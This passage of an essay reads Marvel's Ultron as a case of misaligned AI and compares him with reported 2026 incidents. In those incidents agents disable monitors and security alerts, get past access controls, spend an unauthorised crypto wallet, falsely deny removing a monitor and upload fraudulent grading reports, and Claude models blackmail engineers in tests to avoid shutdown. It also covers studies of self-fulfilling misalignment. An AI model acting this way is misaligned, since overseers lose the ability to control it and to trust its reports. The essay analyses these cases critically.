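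Ultron also has trouble controlling what he makes. In #57 he fails to control the Vision, just as Pym failed to control him. In the film the Avengers steal the new body before he can finish moving into it, which is more bad luck than bad design. They then upload J.A.R.V.I.S. into it. This is close to one of Bostrom's possible safeguards, which is to start with an AI that is not superintelligent, make sure that it is benevolent, and only then make it more powerful. The Avengers do little to make sure that J.A.R.V.I.S. is benevolent, and they fight over whether to go ahead. Banner worries that they are in a loop, building another AI to fix the last one. Philosophy Now's *Avengers Age of Ultron* connects this with the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who argued that each new technology brings problems that people then try to solve with more technology.

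### What Whedon thought he was writing

Ultron's resentment of Stark is the hardest thing to fit into this account. A machine that only wanted peace might kill Stark first, because Stark could stop it, but it would not resent the man who switched it on. Yet when the arms dealer Ulysses Klaue remarks that the film's Ultron sounds like Stark, Ultron cuts off Klaue's arm. He also announces himself to the Avengers within minutes of waking, when a machine set on peace through extinction would have done better to keep quiet until the city was in the air.

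Whedon meant Ultron to be irrational. SlashFilm's *Joss Whedon Explains Ultron As A "Genuinely Disturbed" Robot* quotes him telling *Empire*, "He's not a creature of logic." In *Joss Whedon Dishes On 'The Vision'*, he calls Ultron "completely irrational" and says he wanted a robot who could talk logically and then have "hissy fits". In MovieWeb's report, he compares the story to *Frankenstein* and describes the creation's feelings in words that could also summarize #58: "Well, why was I made? I want to kill Daddy."

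The remark by Joss Whedon that most weakens the misalignment reading comes from an interview quoted by We Got This Covered. Whedon says that Ultron has a point when he speaks, but that the point has nothing to do with the fact that he is mad. He says Ultron hates the Avengers for bringing him into the world, and cannot express this or even understand how much he hates humanity. On this account, Ultron wants people dead and his talk of peace is a rationalisation. Whedon also told Uproxx's *Joss Whedon on creating his beautiful monster for ‘Avengers* that Ultron "will never understand that he's not the hero".

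Ultron's own speeches give some support to this. At the party he already complains that the Avengers won't let humanity evolve, and later he talks about Noah and the dinosaurs and says that God throws stones at the Earth when it starts to settle. A machine that cared only about peace would have no interest in whether anything better came afterwards, so either his goal has drifted or it was never quite peace. Confusing Middle is right that he is disastrously misaligned with human values, but too generous in describing him as perfectly aligned with his stated goal of peace.

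Still, a director's view of a character doesn't settle what the film shows. Without his resentment, Ultron would be a duller character, but he could still reason from Stark's phrase to dropping the city. If he had no task, his hatred would be unexplained, as it was in 1968. The film therefore works reasonably well as a story about misaligned AI, though it isn't a pure case of perverse instantiation. A separate objection is that Ultron's anger may mislead people about real AI, which could be dangerous without any malice.

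A purer case came later, in the animated series *What If...?* (2021), which imagines that Ultron had won. He kills the human race with nuclear weapons, then goes to other planets and wipes out all life in the universe. He has no purpose left until he learns that other universes exist and begins attacking them. This is much nearer to Bostrom's paperclip machine, because his goal doesn't specify when he has done enough.

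### Killing Pym in advance

The film took its title, though not its plot, from *Age of Ultron*, a ten-issue comic that Marvel published between March and June 2013. Brian Michael Bendis wrote it, and Bryan Hitch was the first of several artists. In the comic, Ultron has already conquered the Earth and rules it from the future through the Vision, while the surviving heroes hide. One group uses a time machine to go forward and fight him. Wolverine instead goes back to kill Pym before he can build the robot. The Invisible Woman follows and tries to talk him out of it, but he kills Pym anyway.

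The present they return to has no Ultron, but it is also terrible. The Avengers broke up after Pym's death, an alien war reached the Earth, and the sorceress Morgan le Fay has conquered half the world. Wolverine goes back again and stops his earlier self. Pym, who now knows what is coming, offers not to build Ultron. Wolverine insists that history has to run as it did, so Pym builds the robot with a hidden fail-safe. Years later, when Ultron reactivates, Pym gives Iron Man the code to upload, and Ultron is destroyed before his conquest can begin.

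The story is flawed as a thought experiment about prevention. Wolverine's murder of Pym removes both Pym and Ultron, so the bad world that follows might be due entirely to the loss of Pym, a founding Avenger with decades of useful work ahead of him. In an epilogue, Pym reasonably takes that world as proof that he can do some good, but it doesn't show that the world needed Ultron. The obvious test would be to leave Pym alive and have him build something else. Pym proposes this, but Wolverine refuses for reasons to do with time travel that no real inventor would face.

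The fail-safe is the more interesting idea because an engineer could actually try it. The timing also makes sense, since Pym has to install it before Ultron can object. But Ultron has rebuilt himself many times by the final battle, and it is hard to see why a weakness planted in the first version would still be there. A machine that can redesign itself can look for back doors and has every reason to remove any it finds, so Pym's method works only if Ultron never notices the weakness during all those rebuilds. Bostrom's doubts about keeping a superintelligent "genie locked up in its bottle" apply here as well.

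## Ultron as a misleading picture of AI danger

Lessons drawn from Stark's careless wording or Pym's hidden fail-safe depend on the superhero story resembling the real problem, and several writers have argued that it doesn't. They disagree about how it misleads. Some think Ultron makes people worry about machines that are far too clever, while others think he makes a serious worry look silly or easy to deal with.

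### Too frightening, or not frightening enough

Popular Science's *The Looming Threat of Artificial Unintelligence* came out in spring 2015, a few weeks before the film, and predicted many anxious articles about it. According to the essay, the AI that ruins lives will have nothing in common with Ultron and will be "very, very dumb." For example, a lender's software might reject people because they use a mainly African-American social network, even though nobody intended it to. An armed drone that loses its radio link might continue its task and shoot people who are trying to surrender. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, worried that such cases would produce "victims without perpetrators", which the law handles badly because it looks for somebody at fault. Ultron doesn't illustrate this problem because he is clearly the perpetrator.

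Calo's worry still makes sense, but the prediction about dumb machines has held up poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had hacked another company, Hugging Face, without anyone telling them to, a failure that wasn't caused by a lack of ability. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the incident the first known autonomous cyberattack by an AI.

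In *Artificial Stupidity* (2020), the literary scholar Falk makes a similar complaint and names Ultron. He thinks the public suffers from "Frankenstein Syndrome", a fascination with superhuman machines that distracts it from the stupid ones already in use. His idea of stupidity comes from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. A person may lack the concepts needed to understand a situation, or may have them and apply them in the wrong place. Falk calls the second failing "stupidity of judgement" and thinks learning can make it worse, because it adds concepts to misapply. His main example is GoogLeNet, a 2014 image-recognition program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories and will confidently put anything into one of them. He says such a program will clearly never rebel.

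That was safe to say about GoogLeNet, which can only label pictures. It is less safe to say about the AI agents of 2026, which write and run software and can take many steps without human approval. The idea of stupid judgement has held up better, and it describes at least one of OpenAI's recent incidents very well.

Eden (2016) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report written for policymakers to defend the debate about superintelligent machines against people who thought it ridiculous. In Eden's view, films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* let those people attack a film's plot and believe they had answered the researchers. Nearly all the serious accounts reject the robot uprising and warn instead about indifferent machines, which would harm people because their aims leave people out. Eden considers it a human bias to expect hatred from a machine,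 and mocks the idea of human traits "popping into existence" inside one. Ultron-1 is a very clear example of this idea, since he hates his father within minutes of waking.

A leading AI company now publishes reports on its own misbehaving agents, so Eden no longer needs to argue that the subject is legitimate. Readers can also use those reports to check the claim about indifference.

Godwin, writing in May 2015, thought neither the film nor the comics got the threat right, because a real superintelligence would be harder to see and harder to fight. It could wait, nudge events and carry out a plan over several human lifetimes, with "no dramatic boss fights needed." Ultron puts himself into bodies that the Avengers can hit and chooses a scheme crude enough for them to understand. Godwin still considers the comic's origin more prescient than the film's and prefers it, because in the comic an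 ordinary experiment improves itself and gets out of control without help from an alien stone.

Nobody has yet faced a machine like the one Godwin describes, so his main prediction remains untested. One part of it, that such an AI would be alien and perhaps impenetrable, looks doubtful for now. He mentioned simulating a human brain as a possible way to build one, but developers instead trained their models on enormous amounts of human writing. Many of these models write out their reasoning in plain English, and some of it sounds uncomfortably familiar.

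Raffaele Alberto Ventura's 2015 review in *Philosophy Now* treats the film as a self-portrait of industrial civilisation, whose main theme is responsibility for side effects. Thor swinging his hammer at Ultron reminds Ventura of Ned Ludd, the legendary smasher of looms. Ventura doesn't accuse the film of misinforming anyone, but if he is right, a viewer who takes it as a forecast about AI would miss the danger. That danger would lie in an economy that nobody steers, and Ultron would mislead by presenting it as a single villain. Ventura's point about answering technology with more technology has become more apt. OpenAI now uses AI models to grade other AI models, and Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that on 6 October one of the graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

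### Does danger need hatred?

OpenAI set up a public page of misalignment cases after the Hugging Face hack. By 16 October 2026 it listed 19, most from May or June. Forlini's two articles for *Fortune* describe about ten, and ABC News describes two more from October.

Most of these look like a task pursued too far, and none of the three agents described here seems to have held a grudge against anyone. One agent, working on a research question, got around the controls that had blocked it and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. Another found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and made a payment from it to finish a test. A third had solved its problem without using the web but had been told to include a web citation, so it uploaded a file and cited that.

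"Indifference" doesn't quite describe the agents either, because the first two asked in their written reasoning whether what they were doing was ethical, and then did it anyway. The one with the wallet made a very human excuse, reasoning that the wallet's details were already public, so anybody might steal the money, which was therefore "effectively abandoned." Unlike Whedon's Ultron, which hates people and finds a noble reason for killing them, this agent had a job to finish and used a shabby excuse to spend someone else's money.

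The October cases come closest to the scene in which Ultron shuts down J.A.R.V.I.S. On 3 October, an agent repairing a testing system switched off the automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. ABC News reports that somebody had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and that the agent treated this as a reason to turn off the alerts. This closely matches Falk's stupidity of judgement. In the other case, an agent moving a program removed its monitor so that the result would match a reference version, then told the user that it hadn't.

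OpenAI says this might be "benign" over-persistence, but admits that it has no satisfying explanation. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026), the company has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to evade monitoring. The false denial is hard to explain as zeal. A person caught doing the same would look guilty, but Eden warns against reading human traits such as guilt into a machine.

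The case most like Ultron appears in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). During the training of an unreleased version of OpenAI's Astra model, the model left notes telling itself to disregard its usual constraints. It did so 27 times, which an OpenAI researcher called relatively infrequent. In one note, the model wrote that it did "not answer to corporations or governments" and should "feel no obligation to be subservient." This sounds like Ultron, but the same note describes the user as an equal and contains no wish to hurt anybody. The rejection of obedience is worrying, but it comes without Ultron's resentment of the people who made him. In another case, an earlier model's notes included the advice to "be transparent only if asked," which is concealment, again without any sign of malice.

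These cases are not a fair sample, because OpenAI's reporting is voluntary and the company could omit incidents. A model's written reasoning also may not show everything that drives its behaviour. Still, about a dozen incidents with no visible hatred are evidence that machines can be dangerous without hating people.

Other explanations are more mundane. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that automated graders rewarded cheating during training. When a grader misses a cheat and rewards it, the model becomes more likely to cheat again. OpenAI points to persistence in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A model that works on a hard problem for a long time can solve things that other models can't, but it also has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

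The film's plot would also work without Ultron's hatred, but people mostly remember his contempt. A viewer who has learned from James Spader's Ultron to watch for contempt might well overlook a polite agent that turned off an alarm because it thought somebody wanted quiet.

### Do fictional AIs resemble real ones?

Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, tried to measure the difference. They had a language model list 824 films, series, novels and science books in which an AI or robot behaves well or badly. The model then picked out, from memory, the moments where the machine makes a decision, turned each into a question, and wrote alternative answers. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers.

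Three people labelled a small part of the set, 264 answers to 51 questions, as desirable or undesirable. The main results cover the 189 answers on which they fully agreed. The fictional machines' actual decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro matched it 79.4% of the time when asked whether an answer was desirable, and up to 95.8% when given a written set of rules to check the answer against. Random guessing would score about 52%. One of the rule sets that reached 95.8% was an amended version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which first appeared in a 1942 story.

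*Avengers: Age of Ultron* is on the list of 824 works, but it didn't affect these scores because all 51 questions came from six other works: *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *R.U.R.*, Asimov's "Runaround", *The Terminator*, *WALL-E* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which isn't fiction. In *The Terminator*, the defence computer Skynet attacks because it sees humans as a threat to itself. The language model got this wrong and wrote a Skynet that launches its missiles to preserve life on the planet and declares, "I am not driven by malice. I am driven by logic". This version is the closest thing to Ultron in the questions, and is much nearer to Stark's peacekeeper than to the film's Skynet. The human labellers rejected the launch, and so did Gemini with its rules.

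The comparison is rather unfair to fiction, because writers choose the moments when machines go wrong. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that stories have to interest paying audiences. They also had a model classify the reasons for bad decisions at 13,058 moments in 783 works. Misinterpreted directives were the most common reason, at 14.8%, just ahead of cold utilitarian calculation. Hatred and revenge are not in the top ten. These guesses from the model's memory are weak evidence, but they suggest that Eden and Falk exaggerate how much science fiction is about hostile machines. The 2015 Ultron would fit the most common category, while the 1968 Ultron looks like an exception even among fictional AIs.

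Sermanet and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion from Gemini's scores. They argue that a machine with broad abilities will naturally pick up common sense, so one that could take over the world would be unlikely to misunderstand a request for paperclips. This doesn't follow from their experiment, which only tested how a model judges actions. Bostrom had already noted that a machine might know what people value and not act on it. OpenAI's agent with the wallet is a small example, since it raised the ethical question unprompted and then spent the money.

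Gemini's good judgement was also easy to disrupt. When the researchers told it to swap its ideas of good and bad, its score without rules fell to 23.3%, barely better than that of the fictional machines. Long, detailed rules protected it much better, and with the best set it still scored 92.3%. That set ran to more than 300,000 characters, which makes it hard to check.

### Do the stories do harm?

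The critics don't test their claims about the public. Falk cites the success of Marvel's films, which lead the global box office, as part of the evidence that fear of superintelligence dominates people's imaginations, but that success mainly shows that people enjoy the films. Eden points to the many articles illustrated with the Terminator's face. Neither compares what people believed before and after seeing such a film. They also expect different harms. Falk thinks the public is too frightened to notice everyday software, while Eden thinks it is too amused to take the larger risk seriously, though both could be right about different people.

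The roboticist Alan Winfield, whom Popular Science interviewed in 2015, suggests another harm. People readily see intentions in anything that moves, so they credit robots with more understanding than the robots have. A talking, joking Ultron might encourage this, though Winfield doesn't blame films for it. Attitudes to AI in 2026 also reveal little about Ultron's influence. ABC News reported in October that most Americans thought AI was bad for society and opposed more data centres, but their opposition to data centres is very unlikely to have come from Ultron.

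There is better evidence about whether stories about villainous AIs could affect AI itself. Language models learn from text, including fiction, and a model trained on many stories about treacherous machines might learn to predict that an AI assistant will be treacherous, and then act that way itself. Researchers call this "self-fulfilling misalignment".

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained four fairly small models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in their training data. One model trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, including evil machines such as HAL 9000 from *2001*. The other two trained on ordinary text with about 1% of extra documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other. Some of these documents were science fiction passages and film plots. The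 models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of imaginary situations. The table gives the share of bad choices.

| What the model read | Situations like those in the extra documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

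The extra villains made the model's behaviour slightly worse, and only in situations like those in its training text. The good examples had a far larger effect. Removing text about AI from the training data also helped, but the filter took out sober discussion along with the villains, so this result can't show how much harm the fiction did. The effect of the villains reversed after further training of the kind that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. The model that had been trained on extra villains then behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues think early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away.

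A follow-up in March 2026 makes the danger look smaller still. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model about the size of the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, then on mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the results came out in the expected order. In more realistic tests, where the models held conversations or carried out tasks, the difference between good and bad examples mostly disappeared. Safety training can't explain this, because the researchers had left it out. In one test, the model that had read about villains did better. The researchers suggest that reading about how AI can fail, whether the ending is good or bad, might make the subject more prominent for the model and so help it learn good behaviour later.

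Anthropic's researchers are more willing to blame fiction. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) revisit tests in which the company's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. They think a gap in Claude's safety training led the model to treat the test as the opening of a dramatic story and do what an AI in such a story would do. They write that it "most likely learned these expectations" from science fiction. In support, they found that a Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude.

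The researchers then trained models on new stories about admirable AIs, along with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. But they didn't remove any stories about villainous AIs, so the experiment is stronger evidence that good stories help than that bad ones do harm. They also got very good results from training on conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas, and these conversations had nothing to do with fictional machines.

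None of these experiments tests Ultron himself. A fair test would be hard to design, because much of what people write about him also concerns the Vision, whom he built to kill the Avengers but who refused. If good examples matter more than bad ones, as Tice and colleagues found, a model that read the whole saga might learn more from the Vision than from Ultron.
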